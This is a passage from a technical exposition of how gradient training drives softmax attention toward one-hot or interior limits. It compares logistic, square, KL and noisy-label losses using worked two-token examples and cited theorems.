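Neither term in the bracket is negative, so dropping the second gives a lower bound on the rate of decline. The leader's weight is at least 1/p, because it is the largest of p weights that sum to one, and its lead in value is at least δ, because gaps only grow. So r falls at a rate of at least (δ/p)γr². As in the calculation with two fixed values, this means that 1/r grows at a rate of at least (δ/p)γ. Therefore 1/r is at least 1 + (δ/p)Γ, which is the bound in the theorem.

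That bound is pessimistic, since it treats the lead in value as if it stayed at δ. With two tokens, dividing one gap equation by the other gives an exact relation instead:

(u₁ − u₂)² = δ² + r + 1/r − 2

Late in training, r is therefore close to one over the square of the gap between the value projections. If the initial gap was small, the losing token has a hundredth of the winner's weight once the gap reaches about ten.

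We still need to show that Γ is unbounded. Γ is the total growth of the value projections, so if it were bounded, the projections and the score would be bounded too. But then γ could never fall below some positive number, so its integral, Γ, would be infinite, which is a contradiction.

Varre and colleagues' own argument also gives the rate. The leading projection grows at the rate γs₁, which is at least 1/(p(1 + exp(u₁))), so exp(u₁) grows at least in proportion to t and u₁ at least like log t. Γ grows at least as much as u₁ does. In the other direction, the score rises at the rate

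dū/dt = γ Σ sᵢ²[1 + (uᵢ − ū)²]

which is at least γ/p, because the squares of p weights that sum to one add up to at least 1/p. This forces γ to shrink at least as fast as a constant over t, so Γ can't grow faster than a multiple of log t. It also sends the score to infinity and the loss to zero.

Varre and colleagues also simulated the flow and published the code. The weights approached a one-hot vector, and the value projections spread apart without changing order.

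### Why this is an implicit bias

The loss does not require one-hot attention. If every token has the same value projection c, the score is c whatever the attention weights are, so the loss goes to zero as c grows, even with attention spread evenly.

Gradient flow can produce this solution by itself. If the logits start at zero and the value projections start out identical, no token's projection is above or below the average, so the logits never move. All the projections grow at the same rate, γ/p, and the loss goes to zero while the weights stay uniform. If only some tokens tie for the largest projection, they stay tied and eventually share all the weight equally.

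These tied solutions are unstable. When the weights are nearly equal, a small gap in value projections widens the gap in logits at a rate of γ/p times its size, and the gap in logits widens the gap in value projections in the same way. Both gaps then grow by a factor of about 2.7 whenever Γ increases by p. Since Γ has no upper limit, any difference, however small, eventually becomes large. Random initial values tie exactly with probability zero, which is why Varre and colleagues call their condition on the starting point mild.

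Concentrating attention on one token lowers the loss faster. With uniform weights, the updates to the values are spread over p tokens, and the loss falls roughly like p/t. With all the weight on one token, it falls roughly like 1/t. With ten tokens, uniform attention therefore takes about ten times as long to reach the same loss, but it can reach any loss that concentrated attention can. The value–softmax model favours one token because of the path gradient flow takes, not because concentrated attention can reach a lower loss.

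### Which token wins

Attention concentrates on the token whose value has the largest projection onto β* at the start of training. That token would stay the best one if the values were fixed, but when they are trainable its selection is mostly accidental, because any token could have ended up with an equally large projection. If the initial values are random and independent, each token is equally likely to start with the largest projection.

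Zero initial logits matter for this result, because a token can also start with an advantage in weight. The case of two tokens can again be solved exactly. Suppose one token has the larger value projection and the other has the larger logit. The first token's logit catches up while its lead in value shrinks, and whichever gap closes first decides the outcome. The token with the better value wins if its lead in value is greater than

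2 sinh(h/2)

where h is the amount by which its logit trails at the start and sinh is the hyperbolic sine, sinh(x) = (exp(x) − exp(−x))/2. For a logit handicap of 1, the necessary lead in value is about 1.04. For a handicap of 5 it is about 12, and for 10 it is about 148. A moderately large initial logit gap is thus nearly decisive. Either way, the weights become one-hot unless the starting point lies exactly on the boundary. With two tokens, then, the assumption of zero logits affects which token wins but not whether one does.

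### Replicator dynamics

In replicator dynamics, the evolutionary model to which Varre and colleagues compare their equations, sᵢ is the share of a population that belongs to type i, fᵢ is the fitness of that type and f̄ is the average fitness. The shares change according to

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

The right-hand side is the softmax Jacobian applied to the fitnesses. In the value–softmax model, the Jacobian acts twice, once on the logits and once on the weights:

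dsᵢ/dt = γ sᵢ [sᵢ(uᵢ − ū) − Σⱼ sⱼ²(uⱼ − ū)]

The additional factor of sᵢ makes it much harder for a token with little weight to gain more. Suppose there are two tokens, and the one with 1 per cent of the weight has a value projection that is higher by 1. Its weight grows at a rate of 0.0099 under replicator dynamics, but at only about 0.0002 under gradient flow (leaving out γ), which is 50 times slower.

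The same difference matters in reinforcement learning, where programs often choose actions with softmax probabilities and adjust the logits by gradient steps. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) tested this on a repeated coin-matching game, adding a third action that always lost. The opponent played heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The gradient learner adapted so slowly to the switch that its shortfall against the best fixed action grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of Hedge, a discrete relative of replicator dynamics, stayed constant. The researchers then fixed the gradient learner by skipping the gradient step through the softmax, which removes one of the two Jacobian factors.

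Replicator dynamics and softmax gradient flow also behave differently when there is a tie. If two types are equally fit, replicator dynamics preserves the ratio of their shares. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) studied softmax weights over fixed behaviours with fixed rewards, which is mathematically the same as attention with fixed values. They proved that when two behaviours tie for the best reward and at least one other is worse, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller keeps growing. Their proof also uses the variable exp(−a). The difference in this variable between two tied options never changes.

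They left open whether the weaker of the two eventually loses all its weight. It does, because the sum of the logits is constant. The logits of the worse options go to minus infinity, so the logit of at least one of the best options must go to plus infinity. For the leader among the best options, exp(−a) therefore goes to zero. For a tied option that started with less weight, exp(−a) stays above a fixed positive number, so the ratio of its weight to the leader's goes to zero.

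Training softmax weights therefore slightly favours a single token even when the values are fixed. This effect is weaker than the one in the value–softmax model because it requires unequal initial weights and a worse token that can lose weight to the others. If the initial logits are equal, tied tokens always have equal weights.

The stronger effect comes from the other departure from the biological model, that fitness here increases with a type's share of the population. This would cause polarization even without the additional Jacobian factor. The logits would then follow replicator dynamics, so the gap between two logits would grow in proportion to the gap in value projections, and the token with more attention weight would still receive the larger value updates. The Jacobian factor slows the process and makes an early lead harder to overturn.

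### Deep linear networks

Without the softmax, the model would multiply a trainable matrix V by a trainable vector a directly, which makes it a two-layer linear network. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, studied such networks at any depth, trained on separable data with losses such as the logistic loss. They proved that gradient flow drives the loss to zero and that each layer's matrix, divided by its norm, approaches a rank-one matrix. Adjacent layers also align, so that each layer sends its output in the one direction to which the next layer responds.

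The value matrix in the value–softmax model also becomes nearly rank one. The flow only ever adds multiples of β* to the columns of V, so the total change in V has rank one at every moment, and as that change grows it swamps the initial matrix. The two models differ in which tokens the large part of the matrix involves. In the linear network the equations are

duᵢ/dt = γ aᵢ

daᵢ/dt = γ uᵢ

If a starts at zero, the solution is uᵢ(t) = uᵢ(0) cosh Γ and aᵢ(t) = uᵢ(0) sinh Γ, where cosh(x) = (exp(x) + exp(−x))/2. Every coordinate grows by the same factor, so with initial value projections of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entries of a stay in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 throughout training. With softmax, the same starting point leads to weights of 1, 0 and 0.

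The linear network does not favour any single coordinate. For any rotation R, replacing a by Ra and V by VRᵀ leaves the output the same, and gradient flow runs the same way in the rotated coordinates. Softmax breaks this symmetry because it exponentiates each logit separately and then normalizes the weights to sum to one. The value matrix still approaches rank one, but its large entries are now confined to a single column, the value vector of the favoured token.

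Ji and Telgarsky interpret aligned layers as efficient because none of their size goes to components that cancel when the layers are multiplied. Concentrated attention is efficient in a similar way. With p tokens and uniform attention weights, the value matrix needs a Frobenius norm of at least c√p to reach a score of c. With one-hot weights, it needs a norm of only c, which is ten times smaller when there are 100 tokens. But this comparison leaves out the logits, which have to grow without limit to make the weights one-hot, and Varre and colleagues don't derive their result from any principle of smallest size.

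### What the assumptions contribute

The tokens can be ranked only because the target direction is fixed. Every update to every value vector points along β*, so a token that is ahead is always ahead in the same direction. If the helpful direction changed during training or differed between examples, a token could be ahead in one direction and behind in another, and a single number per token would no longer describe the values.

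The proof also requires that each value vector and each logit can move independently, following its own gradient. Otherwise, the two gap equations no longer hold. It requires continuous time as well, because a large enough discrete step could carry one token past another without the gap between them ever being zero.

The feedback is more general than the theorem. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derived it for a complete attention head trained with cross-entropy, the many-class version of logistic loss. Each position in the text has its own error signal and attention weights, but all positions share the same value vectors. A token's attention logit at a position rises if its value reduces that position's error more than the attention-weighted average value does. The token's value vector moves against the sum of the positions' error signals, each multiplied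 by the attention weight that position gives the token. A token that helps a position more than average therefore gains weight there, which gives that position more influence over the token's value.

When one position attends to a token far more than any other position does, the value update reduces that position's loss in proportion to the square of its attention weight, so doubling the weight quadruples the improvement. If several positions use the token and their errors point in different directions, their updates partly cancel and the value becomes a compromise. The feedback between weights and values can then lead different positions to specialize in different tokens, whereas in the model with one target, a single token wins.

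Agarwal and colleagues analyse one small update, so they can't say where training ends. In a synthetic sequence task, they found that attention became focused sooner under a schedule with a higher learning rate for the values than under standard gradient descent. This is consistent with feedback between attention and values, although the same schedule also lowered the loss faster. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) found a related pattern in larger models. In transformers without a gate on the attention output, attention to the first token and the gradients of that token's value grew together during training.

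## How long does the concentration take?

In the value–softmax model with logistic loss, attention becomes one-hot very slowly. Varre and colleagues show that the weights on the losing tokens fall like 1/log² t, compared with 1/t when the values are fixed. If two tokens start out nearly equal, the loss has fallen to about two millionths by the time one of them has 99 per cent of the weight.

### Why training the values slows it down

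In one example, two tokens start with equal weights and value projections of 1 and −1. If the values stay fixed, the token that loses weight has about 0.009 per cent of the total at time 10,000. If the values are trained too, it still has 1.1 per cent, over a hundred times as much.

The difference comes from γ, the factor that multiplies every update. With fixed values, γ never drops below 0.27 here, but with trained values it shrinks like 1/t, so the cumulative polarization Γ grows only like log t.

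Per unit of Γ, however, trained values concentrate attention faster. The ratio of the leader's weight to another token's grows, per unit of Γ, by at least the leader's lead in value divided by p. With fixed values that lead is constant, so the ratio grows in proportion to Γ. With trained values the lead itself grows in proportion to Γ, so the ratio grows like Γ². This is where the square in 1/log² t comes from. (One inequality in Varre and colleagues' printed proof points the wrong way, but measuring progress in Γ gives the same rate.)

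More tokens make little difference to the eventual rate. The same equations imply that the losing tokens' weights gradually become equal and that their sum approaches 2(1 − 1/p)/log² t. This is at most twice the value for two tokens, although one token can take much longer to pull ahead when there are more of them.

The logit gap grows only like 2 log log t, so late in training, cutting the attention weight on the losing tokens to a quarter requires roughly squaring the training time.

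### Two tokens in numbers

With two tokens, the exact relation between the lead in value and the ratio of the weights gives the weights directly. (Neither form is in Varre and colleagues' paper, but both follow from their equations.) Let d = u₁ − u₂ be the leader's lead in value and δ its initial size. If the weights start out equal, then

s₁s₂ = 1/(4 + d² − δ²)

So 1/(s₁s₂) always grows exactly as fast as d².

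The table shows results for two tokens with initial value projections of 0.05 and −0.05, so δ is 0.1. The lead comes from the formula, and the score and time come from integrating the equations numerically.

| Weight on leader | Lead in value | Score | Loss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.67 | 5.4 | 0.0044 | 280 |
| 95% | 4.13 | 7.1 | 0.00085 | 1,260 |
| 99% | 9.85 | 13.0 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 460,000 |
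| 99.9% | 31.6 | 34.9 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |

Time here means the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, reaching 99 per cent would take 46 million steps. Reaching 99.9 per cent is infeasible, because even at a learning rate of 1, updates to logits stored as 32-bit numbers would round to zero soon after 99 per cent.

In this example, "near one-hot" therefore means only about 85 to 95 per cent of the weight on the leading token after a training run of realistic length. The leader has about 85 per cent if training stops at a loss of 0.01, and just under 95 per cent if it stops at 0.001. If a real head gives one token 99.9 per cent, something other than the slow late phase of this process probably caused it.

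### Bigger leads, faster logits and different step rules

A larger initial lead helps, but only to a point. When δ is small, the late stage of training follows

log t ≈ d + log(8/δ) − 1

so a lead that starts ten times larger reaches any given weight about ten times sooner, at a loss about ten times higher. Starting from projections of 1 and −1, the leader gets to 99 per cent at time 19,000. But 99.9 per cent still takes until about 5 × 10¹³.

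The relative speed of the logits matters much more. If their learning rate is η times that of the values, 1/(s₁s₂) grows η times as fast as d², and the formula becomes

s₁s₂ = 1/(4 + η(d² − δ²))

For the same starting point as in the table above, this gives:

| Speed of logits relative to values | Loss when leader has 90% | Loss when leader has 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 | 0.0044 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
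| 10 | 0.23 | 0.023 |

If the logits learn ten times as fast as the values, the leading token reaches 99 per cent of the attention at time 47 instead of 460,000, while the loss is still easy to measure. If they learn ten times more slowly, changes in the values solve the task almost completely before attention has moved much. Attention has the same one-hot limit in both settings, but it would be very different at the end of a training run of ordinary length.

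Vashisht and Ramaswamy found the same dependence in a model that shares its parameters across many sequences. As long as some attention remains on the uninformative tokens, the scale of the output–value matrix grows like log t. The scale of the query–key matrix grows like log² t times the ratio of the query–key learning rate to the output–value learning rate. In their simulations, a ratio of 100 concentrated nearly all the attention on the informative tokens, while a ratio of 0.01 left attention close to uniform. The loss went to zero in both cases.

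They also trained transformers on real text with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and raised the query–key learning rate by factors of 20 to 100. They then measured the proportion of examples in which a large share of attention fell on words that human annotators had marked as relevant. This proportion rose from 13 to 43 per cent on the question-answering data set SQuAD and from 42 to 77 per cent on a test of subject–verb agreement. Test scores improved by about one point or less on both. Because the measure covers groups of relevant words, the results support the claim that relative learning speed matters, but not the claim that attention selects a single token.

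A rule that rescales all the gradients by the same factor changes only the speed of training, as γ does. With normalized gradient descent, the two tokens in the first table reach 99.9 per cent in under 40 units of time instead of 1.4 × 10¹⁵, but the loss at that point is still 7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Adam rescales each parameter separately, so it can also change the path training takes.

Vasudeva and colleagues proved a result for joint training under a rule of this kind. They train an output vector together with the key–query matrix W, on sequences of two tokens in which one token determines the label and tends to be the longer vector. Their rule normalizes each gradient and shrinks the steps like t^(−2/3) for the output vector and like 1/t for W. The loss falls at least as fast as exp(−ct^(1/3)) for some positive constant c. W grows only like log t, but the attention weight on the losing token still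 falls like a power of t, much faster than 1/log² t. The direction of W approaches its limit at a rate of only 1/log t, compared with t^(−3/4) when the output vector is fixed. This is slower because the steps for W shrink. Vasudeva and colleagues need the shrinking steps for their proof because the loss surface is less smooth when both parts are training.

### Scanning and snapping

*Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes attention that becomes sparser and then almost stops changing. The model has one attention layer followed by a decoder, an output layer that predicts the next token. The last token supplies the query, and the head averages over all the tokens before it.

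Like the value–softmax model, this one replaces the usual matrices with separately trainable numbers, one logit for every pair of query token and context token and one decoder entry for every pair of context token and next token. All of them start at zero. The model ignores word order, scales the attention output to length one, and assumes texts so long that each token's frequency equals its probability. The decoder learns much faster than the attention logits.

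A context token is distinct if it occurs with only one next token and common if it occurs with more than one. In an example from Vashisht and Ramaswamy, who borrowed this set-up, "cat sat on the" leads to "mat" and "dog sat on the" leads to "rug", so "cat" and "dog" are distinct and "sat" and "on" are common. Tian and colleagues proved that the logits of distinct tokens rise. If there is only one common token, its logit falls, but with several common tokens the result needs further conditions.

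The distinct tokens also compete with one another. Let c be the total attention on all copies of a token. For the most frequent distinct token and any rival, the quantity

(c_leader/c_rival)² − 1

equals its initial value multiplied by a growth factor χ, which is the same for every rival. Suppose the leader makes up 20 per cent of the context and two rivals make up 19 and 10 per cent. The leader starts with 1.05 times the attention of the first rival and twice that of the second. Once χ reaches 10, those ratios are 1.4 and 5.6, and once it reaches 100 they are 3.4 and 17. Attention therefore drops the rare tokens first and the close competitors last. This is the scanning phase.

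Scanning lasts for about (K log M)/η_Y steps, where K is the number of possible next tokens, M is the vocabulary size and η_Y is the decoder's learning rate. With 10 next tokens, a vocabulary of 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.5, that is about 140 steps. During scanning, χ grows like a power of t. After a transition, training enters the snapping phase, where χ grows no faster than log t and the mixture of tokens looks frozen even though training continues.

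The growth slows for two reasons. First, as the decoder learns to predict the next token, its error shrinks roughly like (log t)/t, which weakens every update to the logits. Second, the updates depend on how much the contexts of different next tokens overlap. This overlap comes from the common token, and distinct tokens gain attention because they help the model tell the contexts apart. As the common token loses attention, the overlap shrinks, and so do the updates that favour distinct tokens.

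Speeding up the decoder alone makes the snap happen earlier. It also leaves attention denser, because the decoder removes the error before the attention logits have moved far. Late in training, the upper bound on χ is proportional to √(η_Z/η_Y) log t, where η_Z and η_Y are the learning rates of the attention logits and the decoder. Speeding up both layers makes attention sparser at any given late step.

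Tian and colleagues checked this on synthetic data with two possible next tokens and a vocabulary of 30. With equal learning rates, attention concentrated on the most frequent distinct tokens. When the decoder's learning rate was ten times higher, training converged sooner but attention stayed more spread out. In larger synthetic tests, the entropy of attention over the distinct tokens rose with the decoder's speed only once the decoder learned about twice as fast as the attention logits, which fits the theory's assumption of a fast decoder. The optimiser also mattered, since with Adam, attention concentrated on different subsets of distinct tokens at different learning rates. In one- and three-layer transformers trained on WikiText2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, first-layer attention became sparse and then froze, even though the learning rate stayed constant.

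### Does frozen attention contradict the one-hot limit?

Attention keeps concentrating under the formulas of Tian and colleagues, even though they write that it "will not collapse to one-hot", which seems to conflict with the theorem of Varre and colleagues. As they note, the growth factor still goes to infinity in the snapping phase, so the leader's advantage over every rival grows without limit and the common token's weight goes to zero. If one distinct token is more frequent than the others, all the attention is on that token in the limit.

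The disagreement is about what counts as collapse. If the growth factor is at most of order log t, a rival's weight relative to the leader's falls no faster than 1/√(log t), which is even slower than 1/log² t. Between step one thousand and step one million, log t doubles, so under this bound the rival's relative weight can fall by only about 30 per cent. The attention weights would look frozen to anyone watching the training run, even though they still converge to a one-hot distribution.

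The two models also differ in where the weight ends up. In the value–softmax model, it goes to a single position in the text. In the model of Tian and colleagues, every copy of a word has the same logit, so all the weight can go to one word and still be spread over hundreds of positions. Their account of the snapping phase is also less secure than the 2026 theorem, because it assumes a single common token and one query token shared by all next tokens, and treats several slowly changing quantities as constant.

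### Attention that spreads out again

A follow-up paper, *JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), added the feedforward layer that comes after attention in a transformer, trained the two together, and found a conserved relation similar to the two-token formula above. In the simplest version, attention uses exponentials of the logits without softmax's normalization. If everything starts at zero, a token's logit then equals half the sum of the squared feedforward weights on that token. For true softmax, the relation has an extra term and needs further assumptions, but its predictions correlated strongly with the real logits in simulations.

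If the feedforward layer is linear and has a single unit, the weight v on a token grows according to

dv/dt = Δ exp(v²/2)

where Δ measures how often the token occurs and how well it predicts the target. The token with the largest Δ wins everything. Integrating the equation shows that its weight becomes infinite at time 1.25/Δ, while a token with half that Δ stops at a weight of 0.67. Concentration that would take forever under logistic loss is complete here in a finite time. The reason is that Tian and colleagues hold the error signal from the layers above constant, so nothing slows the growth as the model improves. That may be a fair approximation for part of a training run, but not for the end of one.

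With a nonlinear feedforward layer, attention can become sparse and then spread out again. Near a solution, the equation is roughly

dv/dt ∝ (μ − v) exp(v²/2)

so each weight now has a finite target μ. Large targets are reached much sooner: close to its target, a weight with a target of 3 closes the remaining distance about 55 times as fast as one with a target of 1. Attention first concentrates on the tokens that occur most often with the query. The entropy then rises as the weights on the other tokens catch up. The logits stop at finite values, so every token keeps some attention.

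One-layer transformers trained on WikiText showed this fall and rebound in entropy. The top layers of deeper models did too, but the pattern was weaker in the bottom layers. At high learning rates attention became extremely sparse, while the runs with a rebound had the lowest validation loss. Tian and colleagues also examined training checkpoints of OPT and Pythia, two families of public language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In these models, the rebound in attention entropy was less distinct. It was clearer in the effective rank of the top layers' feedforward weights, which the theory predicts should fall and recover along with the entropy. The evidence that attention itself spreads out again therefore comes mainly from the small models.

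## Why does the choice of loss function matter?

Attention keeps moving towards a single token only while the loss has a nonzero gradient. The gradient of logistic loss never reaches zero, so the attention weights become one-hot in the limit. The gradient of square loss becomes zero once the head outputs the target, so training stops with some weight on every token.

Varre and colleagues state the rule in terms of cumulative polarization Γ, the integral of the gradient factor γ over training time. Attention becomes one-hot if Γ grows without limit and stops partway if Γ stays finite. The gradient's rate of decay matters only through its effect on Γ, so their summary that slower decay makes attention sparser works as a comparison of logistic loss with square loss, but not as a general rule.

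### One path, different stopping points

γ multiplies the equations for both the value projections and the logits, so the weights and values follow the same path from the same starting point under any two losses that depend only on the score ū. The choice of loss affects only how fast they move along that path and where they stop.

Where they stop depends on the final score. Each unit of Γ raises the score by at least 1/p, so Γ can't exceed p times the total rise in the score. Conversely, the score can't exceed the largest value projection, and no projection can grow by more than Γ. Γ is therefore finite exactly when the final score is finite, which depends on whether the loss has its minimum at a finite score or only at infinity.

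Dividing the loss by 100 makes training take 100 times as long, but the final weights are the same. Replacing square loss with the fourth power of the error also leads to identical attention weights from the same start, but the training time changes in a different way. Late in training, cutting the remaining error to a tenth takes a fixed amount of extra time with square loss, but about 100 times as long as all the training so far with the fourth power.

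### Square loss

Take a target of length c in the direction β*, with the loss ½‖cβ* − Vσ(a)‖². Varre and colleagues start with V = 0 and unequal attention weights. (Something has to break the tie, and for logistic loss it was the value projections.)

Gradient flow changes each value vector in proportion to its attention weight, in the direction of the residual, which is the target minus the output. The output is zero at first, so the residual points along β*. The value vectors then grow along β*, so the output does too, and the residual never leaves that direction. Every column of V is always a multiple of β*, which means that V has rank one. The equations for the value projections and the logits are the same as for logistic loss, except that now

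γ = c − ū

The score rises at a rate of at least γ/p, and γ is the distance it still has to cover. Therefore

dγ/dt ≤ −γ/p, which gives γ(t) ≤ c exp(−t/p)

The residual shrinks exponentially, and integrating the bound gives Γ ≤ pc. The value projections start at zero, so they all stay between 0 and Γ, and no logit can move by more than Γ² in total. The logits settle at finite values, so attention reaches an interior limit, where every token has a positive weight. The token that started ahead is still ahead, and its lead in value has grown.

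How near the interior limit is to one-hot depends on the length of the target. Suppose two tokens start with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The exact relation between weights and values still holds, so if d is the leader's lead in value,

1/(s₁s₂) = 4.04 + d²

Following the path until the score reaches c gives the end states below. These numbers follow from the equations in Varre and colleagues' paper but don't appear there.

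| Length of target | Γ | Final value projections | Final weight on leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.10 and 0.87 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 5.26 and 2.36 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 12.7 | 10.13 and 2.56 | 0.983 |

Square loss leaves attention spread out only when the target is short. With a target of length 1, both values grow to about the right size before the weights have moved much. The feedback between weights and values has much longer to act if the target has length 10, so an interior limit can look almost one-hot.

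### Regression problems that are harder in some directions

In real regression problems, some directions are usually harder to learn than others. Varre and colleagues put a matrix X between the head's output and the target, so the loss becomes ‖β* − XVσ(a)‖². The condition number of X is the ratio of its largest stretching factor to its smallest. When it is 1, the loss is equally steep in every direction, and when it is higher, gradient descent learns some directions much more slowly than others.

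In simulations with condition numbers from 1 to 5, a higher condition number led to slower convergence and sparser attention. The residual didn't stay in one direction in these runs, so they also show that polarization doesn't depend on the perfect alignment assumed in the proof.

Varre and colleagues attribute the extra sparsity to slow convergence. But slowness alone has no effect when there is only one direction, so something else about these problems must matter, possibly the length of the solution. If X shrinks one coordinate by a factor of five, the head's output has to be five times as large in that coordinate to compensate, and longer outputs lead to sparser attention. The paper doesn't give the solution's length at each condition number, so we can't rule this out from the experiments.

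The other possibility is that the output takes a detour. Suppose two tokens start with zero values and almost equal weights, and the output has to reach (3, 4), which has length 5. If both coordinates are equally easy, the output travels there in a straight line. As long as the logit gap is still small, it grows by a factor of cosh 5, or about 74. Now suppose that the first coordinate is so much easier that the head learns it completely before the second one changes. The output goes to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4), and the logit gap grows by cosh 3 × cosh 4, or about 275. The solution is the same, but the route is 7 units long instead of 5, and the feedback acts along all of it. (The factor isn't cosh 7, about 548, because a lead in the first coordinate doesn't help a token in the second.)

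Poor conditioning can therefore make attention sparser even if the solution has the same length. The calculation supports Varre and colleagues' conclusion, though the extra sparsity comes from the longer route gradient descent takes to the solution, not the longer time it needs.

### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a predicted probability distribution is from a target distribution. Varre and colleagues also simulated the value–softmax model with KL divergence as the loss, treating the head's output itself as the predicted distribution. Attention polarized again, but less strongly than in classification with logistic loss.

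They describe the dynamics as similar to those of regression but don't prove a theorem for this case. The similarity makes sense because the best prediction is the target distribution, which a finite value matrix can produce. Language models also train on a loss of this family, but they first turn the network's output into probabilities with another softmax, which can move the minimum to infinity.

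### An interior limit from any starting point

The argument for square loss above assumed that V starts at 0. Xu and colleagues removed this assumption. Their theorem covers any finite initial values and logits, any single target vector, and any positive learning rate η for the values relative to the logits. It doesn't require the values to line up with the target or the tokens to keep their order.

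The proof has three steps:

- The sum of the squared weights is at least 1/p, so learning the values is enough to shrink the residual exponentially. If its initial length is ρ, its length at time t is at most ρ exp(−ηt/p).
- The total movement of the values is therefore finite, and their size never exceeds B = ‖V(0)‖ + pρ.
- The logits move no faster than the size of the values times the length of the residual, so their total movement is at most C = pBρ/η.

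Finite logits give positive weights, and the bound on their movement gives each token an explicit minimum weight:

sᵢ(t) ≥ sᵢ(0) / (sᵢ(0) + exp(2C)(1 − sᵢ(0)))

This minimum is extremely loose. In the two-token example with a target of length 1, C is 4 and the trailing token's guaranteed weight is only 0.0003, while its final weight is 0.425. With a target of length 10, C is 400 and the guaranteed weight is about 10⁻³⁴⁸, while the final weight is 0.017. The theorem rules out a one-hot limit but gives almost no information about how even the weights will be.

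The same argument works for other losses, provided the squared gradient stays between two fixed multiples of the loss (measured from a minimum of zero). Xu and colleagues tested one such loss, square loss with an added cosine term, and their simulations stayed within the predicted bounds. Logistic loss fails the condition because, when the loss is small, its gradient is about as small, so the squared gradient is far smaller than any fixed multiple of the loss.

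### When the values learn slowly

If the values never change, square loss can push all the weight onto one token, or onto the few tokens whose values surround the best available output. Xu and colleagues showed that when the values learn slowly, at a rate set by η, the weights stay within a constant times η of their fixed-value path up to any fixed time. With a small enough η, the weight on the tokens that would lose it under fixed values therefore falls below any chosen threshold at some point in training. But for every positive η, training ends at the interior limit, where those tokens still have some weight.

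They checked this with the triangle of value vectors from their fixed-value example and the target (0.35, −0.20), with η from 0.01 to 0.16. Up to time 40, the largest deviation from the fixed-value path grew almost exactly in proportion to η. The token that loses all its weight when the values are fixed kept some weight in every run with trainable values.

Xu and colleagues call this concentration transient, but that doesn't mean attention has to spread out again. Consider two tokens with equal weights and value projections of 1 and 0, and a target of 3 in the same direction. With fixed values, the best the head can do is put all its weight on the first token. When the values learn too, the exact relation becomes

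1/(s₁s₂) = 4 + (d² − 1)/η

and following the flow until the score reaches 3 gives:

| Learning rate of values relative to logits | Final weight on second token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 1.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.13% |
| 0 (fixed values) | 0 |

In this example, the second token's weight falls throughout training. By the time the values have minimized the loss, the weights are already concentrated, and they stay that way because the gradient has vanished. At a rate of 0.01, every token keeps some weight in the limit, but a plot of the attention weights would look one-hot.

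With a finite target, the learning-rate ratio therefore changes the outcome, whereas with logistic loss it changes only how soon attention approaches the same one-hot limit.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained a one-layer transformer with cross-entropy on HateXplain, a data set for detecting hate speech, and found that this ratio had a large effect. At equal learning rates, the words that annotators had marked as relevant did not receive a large share of the attention in any example. When the queries and keys learned 30 times as fast, they did in 43.5 per cent of examples, while test accuracy rose only from 55.7 to 56.9 per cent. The difference lasted until the end of training, though a finite run can't show whether it would last forever.

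### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Logistic loss has its minimum at infinity only if the answer is certain. Suppose instead that the same input has the positive label with probability y and the negative label otherwise, with y between 0.5 and 1. If P = 1/(1 + exp(−ū)) is the probability that the model gives to the positive label, the expected loss is

−y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P)

Its derivative with respect to the score is P − y, so the gradient factor becomes

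γ = y − P

With y = 1 this is the same γ as before, and it stays positive forever. With y below 1, it reaches zero when the model's probability is correct, at a score of

ū = log(y/(1 − y))

Beyond that score the model is overconfident. The value projections and logits follow the same path as for the other losses but stop at a finite point. Γ is at most p times the rise in the score, so it is also finite, and attention has an interior limit.

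If the score starts too high, γ is negative, so the flow runs backwards along the same path and attention becomes more even. In the limit of small steps, individual examples with opposite labels also push the weights back and forth along one path, so their disagreement doesn't make attention more concentrated.

For two tokens that start with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and zero values, the flow ends as follows:

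| Probability of the more common label | Final score | Final weight on leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.73 | 1 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.89 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.96 |
| 1 | no limit | 1 |

The score of 1 in the second row gives the same weight as the square-loss target of length 1 because both runs follow the same path and stop at the same point. If one label in ten is wrong, the second token keeps about a third of the attention.

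Ordinary logistic regression shows the same division. Its coefficients grow without limit on separable data, and Soudry and colleagues extended that result to other decreasing losses that reach their minimum only at infinity. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) describes how gradient descent converges to a single finite solution when the data make the loss strongly convex. Data cannot be strictly separated if the same input occurs with both labels.

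### What this means for language models

The noisy-label result may not rule out one-hot attention in language models, even though most contexts have several reasonable continuations, because a model also has to learn which tokens do not follow a given context. After "She is excellent at her role as a", the next word could be "doctor" or "lawyer", but not "run". *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024), which gives this example, analyses the tokens that can follow a context separately from those that cannot.

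Thrampoulidis trained only the output layer and kept the vectors that represent the contexts fixed. When two tokens both follow a context in the training data, the gap between their output logits converges to the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. The gap between these tokens and those that never follow the context grows without limit, because softmax can't give a token a probability of exactly zero. The output layer's weights therefore have one part that converges and another that keeps growing in a max-margin direction. Li and colleagues found the same structure in attention logits.

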